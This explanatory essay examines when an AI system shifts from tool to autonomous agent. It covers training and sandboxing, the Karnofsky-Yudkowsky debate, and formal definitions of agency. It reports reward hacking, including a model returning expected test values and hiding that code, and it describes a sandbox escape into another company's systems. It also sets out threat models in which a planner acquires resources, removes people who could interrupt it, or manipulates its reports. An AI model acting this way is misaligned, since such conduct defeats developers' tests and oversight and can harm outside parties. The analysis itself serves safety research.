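# When an AI system stops being a tool and becomes an autonomous agent

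## Models, training runs and release

In discussions of AI safety, a tool is a system that produces an output for a person to use, and an agent is a system that chooses actions for their effects on the world. A program that drafts a letter on request is a tool, while one that reads a mailbox, decides which letters need an answer, and writes and sends the answers is an agent, or at least much closer to one. People were already disputing in 2012 whether a highly capable AI could remain a tool. Some people who worry about losing control of AI now also fear that a system could become an agent while its developer is still training it, before anyone outside the company has used it.

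How seriously to take that fear depends partly on ordinary facts about how companies build, test and sell AI models.

### How a developer makes a model

The systems at issue are large language models. A model's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts automatically. A training run is one continuous process of adjustment that ends in a new model or a new version of an existing one.

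Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty and repeats this over trillions of words of text. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, this text included public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Predicting text well requires grammar, facts and some knowledge of how computer programs work. A pretrained model therefore contains a great deal of knowledge, but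 it has no settled tendency to answer a question or finish a job.

That tendency comes from post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and the algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scores well. For example, the task might be to repair a broken program that comes with automatic tests. The model doesn't need to be shown a correct repair. It makes, say, eight attempts, and two pass the tests. The algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average of the eight, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the two successes more likely and those in the six failures less likely.

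However, a score can go up for the wrong reason. An attempt that deletes the tests may score as well as one that fixes the program, unless someone checks for this. Getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists it among the behaviours that will create more serious risk as models grow more capable.

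Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text correctly, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for whatever choices led to a result. Reinforcement learning is therefore the more relevant phase for distinguishing tools from agents, and its share of training is growing. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements in ability increasingly come from post-training.

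Developers save copies of a model's parameters during training, which Anthropic calls snapshots. Each snapshot is a complete working model that staff can test or use while training continues from the same point. A single product name can therefore cover a series of somewhat different models, and a test of one snapshot gives only indirect evidence about the next. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful only" version of a model, without safeguards, for some of its tests of dangerous abilities.

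### From answers to actions

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. The scaffold is the software around the model that lets it take repeated actions, use programs and keep notes. It works in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of available programs, such as a search engine, a web browser or a system for running code. The model's reply may contain a request, in a fixed format, to run one of these programs with particular inputs. The scaffold runs the program, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which replies again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost, or a person stops it.

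Engineers call the programs a model can ask to run "tools" and the request a "tool call". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a tool call as a response that triggers a tool to run. These terms are confusing because, in the control debate, a system that makes hundreds of tool calls in pursuit of a goal is an agent, not a tool.

The same parameters can serve as a tool or as an agent. In a chat window, the user copies out the suggested command, runs it and pastes the error message back in. A scaffold automates those steps. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* gives the example of a holiday planner that books flights, restaurants and lodging, and tries another airline when the best flight is full. With a chatbot, the traveller would have to report that the flight was full and ask again.

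Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. A scaffold's settings determine how much of the system's activity a person sees. The scaffold can wait for approval before every command, only before risky ones, or not at all.

Code written by a model can do anything the computer permits, and in a large training run nobody reads it before it runs. Developers therefore run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside. Training needs sandboxes as much as testing does, because each of the eight attempts at the broken program would be unread code that has to be run. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now nests three barriers in its research systems. One restricts what the model may touch, a virtual machine separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole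 cluster off from the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

A model can run on a different computer from the one it controls inside the sandbox. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model's parameters were on a separate system, so breaking out of the machine it controlled would not have given it a copy of itself. Sandboxes do fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got past the controls around a security test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

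### One model from training to release

During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, early signs pointed to very strong general abilities. Anthropic had previously let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, but it held back the first usable version of this model for 24 hours. During that time, a small group had access while specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's own coding agents, looked for signs that the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own parameters. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning consistent aims at odds with what the developer intended, and the research leadership lifted the block.

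Anthropic began letting its staff use the model on 24 February 2026, while it was still in development, through Claude Code, a scaffold for programming work. The company gathered reports from staff, automatically scanned records of their sessions, and changed the training at several points in response to bad behaviour. It later wrote that the 24-hour check had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored internal use.

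Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model, and some outside pilot users had earlier versions of it. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced limited access for partner organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity. It decided against making the model generally available, largely because the model could on its own find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

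On 9 June Anthropic released a successor model to the general public as Claude Fable 5 and to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Their system card (Anthropic, 2026) calls them "two configurations" of one model. Fable 5 has safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a less capable model, and Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards. Release, meaning availability to people outside the developer, therefore comes in degrees, and the same parameters can be generally available in one form and restricted in another. Staff may also use a model for substantial work before its release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, during prerelease testing, the November versions helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise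 have been infeasible.

OpenAI divides the sequence in much the same way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, names three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, 日本時事新聞 reports, and the protections change as it moves:

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
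|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

Alignment here means training that makes a model behave as its developer intends. OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, when a model may not have finished its safety training. Research can also involve larger groups of agents than the public ever uses (the company cites 10,000 working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics), and training produces too many actions for people to review individually. Internal deployment then gives the model access all at once to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure.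 OpenAI describes this step as a large change in risk.

### The argument in numbered form

The fear of a crossing inside the developer rests on an argument with three premises.

1. Tools and agents differ in a way that matters for control.
2. A system can cross from one to the other abruptly, within one training run.
3. The developer runs the system before anyone else does.

**Conclusion:** the crossing can happen inside the developer, and checks made at release come too late.

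Premise 1 is true only if people have to do something different to stay in control of an agent than to stay in control of a tool. With a tool, a person reads the output and decides whether to act on it, so a check on that decision covers most of what can follow. An agent's actions may take effect before anyone has read anything. The premise can hold even if the change from tool to agent is gradual, provided that safeguards that work for the most tool-like systems fail for the most agent-like ones, and that people can tell roughly where a given system falls between them. It also matters whether the scaffold or the trained parameters make the system an agent. If it is the scaffold, the developer can switch it off and have a tool again. If it is the parameters, removing the scaffold takes away the system's means of acting but not its tendency to act.

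Premise 2 depends on more conditions. "Abruptly" has to be measured against something, and the natural choice is how often the developer tests its snapshots. A change that takes three days is abrupt for a company that tests weekly and gradual for one that tests hourly. "Within one training run" means that the change must come from the parameters, so that a later snapshot behaves as an agent where an earlier one, in the same scaffold, did not. A better scaffold around an old model would not count, nor would a leap between two released models if several runs and months of work separate them. It is also debatable what counts as one run, because developers treat reinforcement learning as a separate undertaking. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was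 still on hold. If pretraining and reinforcement learning count as one run, there is more opportunity for a model to become an agent within a single run than if they count as two.

On a weak reading, premise 3 says only that the developer runs the model in order to train it, which reinforcement learning involves by definition. The conclusion depends on a stronger reading, that the developer runs a capable version for long enough, and with enough access to real systems, for something to go wrong while outsiders still have no access. This reading is meant to cover cases like the internal OpenAI model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI designed that model to work autonomously for very long periods and gave staff limited, monitored use of it.

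If premises 2 and 3 hold, a system can cross from tool to agent while still inside the developer. The claim that release checks come "too late" also requires that serious harm can happen before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that it can in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). According to METR, crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys make sense because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful model can endanger the public while only its maker has it. Thieves may steal the parameters, employees may misuse the model, and AI agents may pursue goals nobody intended, possibly as early as training. Theft and misuse would be dangers even if the model were purely a tool. METR still wants tests before release, but it also wants dangerous-capability tests earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

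METR's case does not depend on speed, so its conclusion might hold even without premise 2. Suppose a model took a year to become an autonomous agent, with each version slightly more autonomous than the last. Staff would still be working with autonomous versions before any outsider received one, and a check at release would still come after that. An abrupt change would mainly affect the remedy. If the change is slow, a developer who tests every snapshot can see it coming and stop. If it is fast, a clean test result is weak evidence about a snapshot taken a few days later, so the safeguards have to be in place before anyone knows whether the model needs them.

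## Can a capable AI system remain a tool?

If a highly capable AI could remain a tool, its developer would not need to watch for the point at which it becomes an agent. People have debated whether this is possible since at least 2011, but they often conflate two questions. The first is whether a system can be extremely capable and still only produce outputs for people to use. The second is whether developers who could build such a system would stop there or go on to build agents. Someone can believe such a system is possible and still expect agents to become widespread.

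### The route planner

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute was a small nonprofit that expected advanced AI to be catastrophic unless someone first worked out how to give it safe goals. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces the critique's section on tools. Karnofsky complained that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent.

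His counterexample was Google Maps. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can print that route or change the settings if they dislike it. The software is far better at planning routes than the user, yet it has no motive to trick anyone.

In Karnofsky's general account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. The tool then reports that action, its probable results and other actions that score well, while the agent carries the action out. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this. He thought people should expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, to run as a tool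 by default.

He had already tried the idea on Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, in a phone call and six weeks of emails. In that exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he sketched the program:

1. Turn the user's request into a scoring rule, U.
2. For each possible action *a*, predict the outcome from a fixed body of data, D.
3. Score each outcome and keep the best action found so far.
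4. Report the best action.

In symbols, the program finds the *a* that maximises U(prediction(*a*, D)). A programmer could turn it into an agent just by changing "report" to "execute" in step 4. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function had to do anything that existing people and computers couldn't. He told Tallinn that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you somehow connect the car to it.

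He agreed with Tallinn that such a system would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he worried about someone using it to take over the world. The remedy for that danger is to control who has access to the system and to put checks on them, which is a different task from giving a machine good goals.

Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance in the essay. Some people expected AGI to come from a program rewriting its own code. He replied that a tool could take part in such a process, which would stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Others had pointed out that a good planner needs fresh data, and that collecting data is an action. Karnofsky's tool would treat its data as fixed, and if more data would help, it would recommend collecting some and explain why.

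### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that each line of the sketch contained a hidden problem about as hard as the ones the institute was already working on, though he did not say that a tool of this kind was impossible.

A planner usually can't evaluate every possible action. A plan with twenty steps and a hundred options at each step has 10^40 versions, too many for any computer to try. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. A computer can work out the result of any sequence of moves exactly, but researchers still needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner for real problems has to use shortcuts, so its plan will depend on those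 shortcuts as well as on the user's request.

"Report" is harder still. There are many ways to describe a complicated plan, and the program needs a criterion for choosing what to show. Suppose the criterion is that the user should end up with accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky borrowed a case from a forum commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the answer true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the criterion is a good outcome, the program may say something false because believing it would lead the user to do the right thing. If the criterion is the user's happiness, the program has a reason to talk the user into taking drugs.

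I find this the strongest part of the reply.

A system that chooses its words for their effect on the reader is an agent, because its reporting is a kind of action.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the plans they were shown. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm by inspection that the protein will fold as predicted. After a dozen such answers, the user is taking the plans on faith, so their approval provides little protection by then.

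The rest of the reply was about whether the institute had been negligent. Yudkowsky argued that tools were not the obvious default, since most software acts without waiting for a person's approval. His examples were a computer reallocating its memory, a car adjusting its fuel mix, and a trading program placing orders within microseconds. He also argued that building a safe planner would require the same specialists as building a safe agent, because the two would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behavior.

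Karnofsky responded in the comments with a procedure. He supposed that someone had a workable approximation of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeking agent. The program would calculate the best policy, then use fixed routines to print it in readable form and answer questions about it. These routines would have no goal of their own, so they would not be trying to manipulate the reader. People would inspect the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means. They would automate more only after many good results.

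Yudkowsky objected that a fixed routine would have nothing readable to print, because AIXI's internal models could take any form. The routine also couldn't describe a plan's effects without some idea of which effects people care about. For example, one plan for rescuing a grandmother from a burning house might destroy her music collection, while another saves it. A summary that doesn't mention the collection would leave out something that matters to her, but a list of every physical consequence would never end.

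Karnofsky pointed out that nobody could make sense of the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but people can judge the result from the map on the screen. Developers improve ordinary software like this by running it and looking at the results. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to find out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky guessed that the winners had good interfaces for finding this out, but neither man persuaded the other.

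Language models have since turned out closer to Yudkowsky's Netflix example than to Google Maps. No programmer wrote the rules by which they choose an answer, and they have no separate list of scored options to display. How well people can check the answers depends on the subject. Factoring a very large number is hard, but anyone can quickly check the result by multiplying the factors, whereas there is no such test for advice on strategy or medicine. Gwern Branwen notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the people who rated answers for OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 were easily fooled by text that was fluent but wrong, or that went beyond their own knowledge. Karnofsky's inspection step works where answers are easy to check, which is not always where people most want a superhuman adviser.

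### Search inside a tool

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible superintelligent systems into types. Oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. An oracle would tell a traveller the fastest road, a genie would drive her to the address and wait for the next request, and a sovereign would manage her travel for as long as it ran. Tallinn had already used these three types in his emails to Karnofsky. Bostrom added a fourth type, tools, which are software that nobody designs to have goals. Karnofsky had insisted on the difference between a tool and an oracle because the institute tended to imagine an oracle as an agent locked in a box.

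Bostrom doubted that leaving out a designed goal would be enough to keep a system a tool. In a passage that Branwen quotes, a programmer specifies what counts as a solution and leaves the software to search for one. If the search is sophisticated, the software may begin by planning which areas to explore first, what data to gather, and how to use the available computing power. It might rank these plans by the probability of finding a solution in the time allowed. More computers would raise that probability, and so would getting rid of anyone who might interrupt. A plan that starts with both could therefore rank highest, although nobody asked for it, and the software might carry it out as part of the search. Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build an agent openly, so that its programmers could see what criteria it was acting on.

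The trouble would come in steps 2 and 3 of Karnofsky's sketch, before the program reports anything. Tallinn had the same worry in 2011. He called the prediction function "a rug" under which the sketch swept every difficulty. Karnofsky pointed out that people predict the results of actions without performing them, and he saw no way for a formula working on digital inputs to interfere with the world.

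The disagreement depends on what the system can access and do during its search. A calculation confined to one machine, with no network connection and no ability to start other programs, can't acquire more computers, no matter how highly it ranks that option. But many current models can write and run code or search the web while looking for an answer, so the calculation itself has some power to act, even if the user sees only a report.

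Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, later proposed a different design in a dialogue with Yudkowsky, which the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts. His planner would take a description of a situation and a goal and return a plan, whether or not the situation was real. It would handle defeating Voldemort the same way as ending world hunger. Yudkowsky accepted that the design was coherent and might be somewhat safer. But he said the same planner, with no internal changes, would be dangerous if someone gave it the actual world as its hypothetical, because the danger was in the planning. The dialogue's moderator described such a planner as "only one line of outer shell command away" from the system Yudkowsky feared.

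Astral Codex Ten adds a thought experiment about a perfect text predictor. To correctly continue a story about what a malevolent superintelligent agent does next, the predictor must contain an accurate model of such an agent. Connecting its output to something that carries out the actions would then make it act as that agent. Both cases suggest that a capable tool would already contain most of what an agent needs, though neither shows that such a tool is impossible.

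### A design meant to stay a tool

The most detailed plan for avoiding this is Scientist AI, a system proposed by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio is one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind current AI. He and his co-authors divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They argue that dangerous agency requires all three. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and, if the design works, no goals.

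It has two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the available data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how probable Y is by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, data) = sum over theories T of P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data)

Suppose the system is asked whether a drug will help a certain patient, and there are two theories of how the drug works. The first has a probability of 0.7 and gives the drug a 0.9 chance of helping. The second has a probability of 0.3 and gives it a 0.2 chance. The system should return 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

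For any given question, data and set of theories, only one probability is correct, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. This partly meets Yudkowsky's demand for a criterion, since the system aims at the right probability and has no aim concerning the user.

A prediction can be accurate because it changes what happens, as in the case of the despairing patient, whose prediction came true because he heard it. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues propose asking the AI to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or can't affect events. A forecast of the patient's death would then depend on his disease and not on his reaction to the forecast. They also want Scientist AI to separate what people say from what is true. Unlike an ordinary language model, it would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote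 it, and would infer whether the sentence was true as a possible hidden cause of its being written.

They have three uses in mind: helping scientists, helping to design safer and more capable AI, and guarding against agents. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. In the short term, they plan to make a guardrail by further training an existing model. Later, they plan to train a new system from scratch to avoid both the habits that models pick up by imitating humans and the side effects of reinforcement learning.

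The proposal has several weak points, some of which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee of a single correct answer applies only to perfect training, which no real network achieves. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the right answers, and so make it safer, but no full-scale system exists yet to test this. A guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so non-agentic AI would have to keep up with the best agents. Yudkowsky's point about the music collection applies here too, because a system can't estimate the probability of harm until someone has decided what counts as harm.

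Users could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, having other software carry out each answer, and feeding the results back in, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025. Tallinn described the same method in 2011, imagining a trivial "master" program that keeps asking an oracle which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the system to screen the questions and answers. They also call for legislation and international treaties, because they don't believe technical measures alone can solve the problem.

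A capable AI tool seems possible, at least in the sense that nobody in this debate has shown otherwise. Pretraining offers some support because it involves no action in the world. Whether the system remains a tool depends mostly on what people attach to it.

### Whether developers will stop at a tool

Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether it would be trivial to turn his planner into a genie or a sovereign by adding a loop. "Probably though not definitely," Karnofsky replied. He doubted that anyone sensible would add the loop while doing so was unsafe, because the planner would already be so useful without it. In the essay, he argued that people racing for power who were reckless enough to let an AGI loose as an agent would ignore safety theory anyway, so the world would need security measures to stop them. Tallinn thought too many things had to go right. The first AGI would have to be a tool, have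 no side effects, and never be used to build another kind of AGI. He gave the combination less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1% once he had weighed the other evidence.

A systems administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described a less dramatic way for a tool to become an agent. When he wants something done, he first writes a program that answers the question. Once it answers reliably, he gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. He does this to avoid being bothered, not because of a race for power. Karnofsky's own procedure ended similarly, with more automation once people trusted the results. On this view, being a tool is a stage of testing, and the more reliable the system proves, the weaker the case for keeping a person between its answers and any action.

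Branwen turned this into a general economic argument. A person who has to approve each step limits the speed of the whole process. If human review takes up half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed, and if review takes up nine-tenths, the gain is at most about 11%. As the AI improves, the person accounts for more of the delay, so removing the person becomes more valuable. Chess showed a similar problem with quality. In contests between teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves and later picked among moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, by Branwen's account, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. People also tend to want the result more than the advice, as when they use a route planner to get somewhere.

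Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. For example, a program might have to find a cut-off between 0 and 1 by learning whether individual numbers are above or below it. With randomly chosen numbers, it needs roughly 1,000 examples to find the cut-off to within a thousandth. If it can choose each number itself, it needs about 10, because it can halve the remaining range every time. Some skills are almost impossible to learn from passive data. A robot arm moving at random hardly ever grips an object, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An arm that can test its best attempt and adjust will improve. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, started by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

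He also offers a short proof that the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only report. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't address safety.

The learning argument is narrower than it first seems. Many of the "actions" on Branwen's list take place inside a network or its training, such as attending to one part of an image or choosing which example to study next. A developer could use them all and still build a system that only answers questions, so they don't make a system an agent in the sense that worries people. The growing role of reinforcement learning does support the argument where systems learn by trial and error on tasks with consequences.

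Branwen even doubts that Google Maps is a tool. Google presumably experiments on its users constantly to increase usage, and drivers who follow the directions change the traffic that later directions must account for. In his view, the service as a whole acts on the world and adjusts to the results, with a goal its users can't see, so he calls it a "secret agent". That stretches the word "agent", but a program that only displays routes can still be part of a larger system that pursues an outcome.

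Eric Drexler made the main economic case that capable AI can remain a tool in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, such as translating a document, designing a part or testing a program. Developing AI is also a set of such tasks, so progress could accelerate without any single system rewriting itself. The general intelligence would belong to the whole collection, including the services that create new services. Drexler still accepted that agents could be dangerous. The forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

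"Tool" has a different meaning in this argument. Astral Codex Ten, summarising Drexler's side, counts a self-driving program as a tool because it can only drive. But the program acts on the road without asking anyone, which makes it an agent with a narrow job. In Drexler's scheme, safety comes from the limits on each job, and a service can act freely within them. Bostrom had already objected to relying on special-purpose software. He wrote that a modern economy has too many tasks, and they change too quickly, so software that could learn new tasks by itself would have great advantages. Events have supported Bostrom on this point, since one language model now does work that would once have needed dozens of separate programs. Scaffolds still impose a weaker form of Drexler's limits by capping the time, cost and permissions for each job.

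AI companies already sell agents, which settles the question of whether they would stop at tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements from that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" within months. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents", xAI used similar language for its Grok 3 model, and Google announced agents that could learn a task from one demonstration. These were sales pitches, but the products exist, including coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

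Karnofsky's forecast looked better for a while. When *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* examined it in April 2023, the best-known AI products were chatbots, which were surprisingly general and mostly just answered questions. He was right that one system could run as either a tool or an agent, but wrong to expect developers to settle for the safer tool mode.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled once thinking that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why AI experts seemed unworried. He no longer believed they had a good reason of that kind, though he did not say that a capable tool was impossible. He now works at Anthropic on its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. Dario Amodei, who took part in the 2011 phone call with Tallinn, runs the company.

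Tool mode also offers less protection than Karnofsky expected. He saw no reason for a tool to deceive its user, since Google Maps, for example, gains nothing by it, but the reinforcement learning developers now use to train models can create a reason. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. If Anyone Builds It quotes a user who found that the model had started putting such code in other files, where it was harder to spot. Even if a developer took away a model's ability to run commands, the person reading its code would still have to look for tricks like these.

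## What makes a system an agent

When a system stops being a tool and becomes an agent depends on what an agent is, and AI researchers have no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent report that OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires a language model to direct its own process and tool use. A program that follows a fixed script to renew a subscription arguably meets OpenAI's description but not Anthropic's.

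More careful definitions come from philosophy and from research on causal models. They agree that people are agents and stones are not, but they disagree about a thermostat, a chess engine, a chatbot without tools, a coding system that works for hours, and a group of such systems.

### Beliefs and goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well, and that there is no further hidden fact to discover. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. The observer works out what the system should believe and want, then expects it to do whatever serves those wants. The physical stance instead predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's physical makeup.

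Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss some of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, while someone who claimed that the stone wants to reach the ground would still have to explain that path. A human opponent cannot hope to predict a game-playing computer's moves by tracing its code, but can make useful predictions straight away by assuming that it wants to win.

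This makes agency depend partly on what the observer knows. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett for people working on AI safety, accepts this. It recommends that they stop debating whether future systems will "be agents" and instead ask how much sense it makes to treat a particular system as one, given the available information.

Dennett's test is hard to apply to language models. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of describing them as agents as good evidence that they are agents, but it also discusses the objection that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users or prompts, whereas a real belief shouldn't change because someone rephrased the question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers know roughly what a dog wants, such as food or safety, so they can infer its beliefs from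 what it does. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything. Actions also help people judge what someone believes, as when a man says the ice is safe but walks around the pond. A chatbot gives observers no actions to compare with its words, so when it contradicts itself, they have only its text to go on.

A more basic objection is that inferring agency from outward behaviour is circular. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that this makes behaviour the definition of agency, so a good imitation of an agent counts as one. Dennett could accept that result, but researchers who can't have to look inside the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which studied a language model moving through a two-dimensional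 grid towards a goal. They compared its moves with the best possible ones and then examined its internal representations. The model had a rough map of the grid that included its own position and the goal's, and its moves broadly fitted that map. This is evidence of more than imitation, although a small grid is a much simpler setting than an office computer.

### Agent or device: a worked example

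Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" explanation is a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating". An "agent" explanation names a goal, such as "keep the room close to the setting", and derives the actions from it. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

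P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device is a table that picks the next move from the previous move and whatever is in the cell ahead. With four moves and six kinds of cell, a table has 24 entries, and there are more than 10^14 possible tables. The agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and are allowed to make mistakes. To calculate the probability of the triangle's behaviour if it is a device, they take a weighted average over all the devices, and they do the same with all the agents.

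In one trial the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues give the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation. The agent explanation scored 11.31 and the device explanation 18.16. Converting back:

- P(behaviour | agent) = e^−11.31 ≈ 0.0000122
- P(behaviour | device) = e^−18.16 ≈ 0.000000013
- P(agent | behaviour) ≈ 0.0000122 / (0.0000122 + 0.000000013) ≈ 0.999

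The behaviour is about 940 times as probable if the triangle is an agent as if it is a device. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the scores were 37.48 for agent and 18.01 for device. Lower scores are better, so this result favours the device by more than 200 million to one.

The answer also depends on the observer's initial estimate of the probability that the system is an agent. If that estimate was 1%, the trip to the balloon would raise it to about 90%, rather than 99.9%.

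The result depends even more on which agents the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the observer considered agents that could change goals, the agent explanation scored 30.30, much better than the device explanation's 64.49 (lower is better). When the observer considered only agents that kept one goal throughout, the agent explanation of the same movements scored 92.14, worse than the device explanation. This matters for language models because their apparent goal can change with every new request.

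Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as "on the knife edge" because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. A result near 50% means that neither description is clearly better, not that the thermostat is half an agent. A mechanical description of the neural network that proposed moves in the Go program AlphaGo would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. The network therefore looks like an agent even if it only reacts to each position without planning ahead.

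### Changing what the actions do

If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, a test based only on behaviour could mistake it for something that wants the water to stop. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example against the Bayesian approach in *Discovering Agents*. They also object that the approach struggles when a system has very few possible behaviours, because even the plainest description is then already short.

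"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions affected the world in a different way. A rock in a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't move if the pipe were wider.

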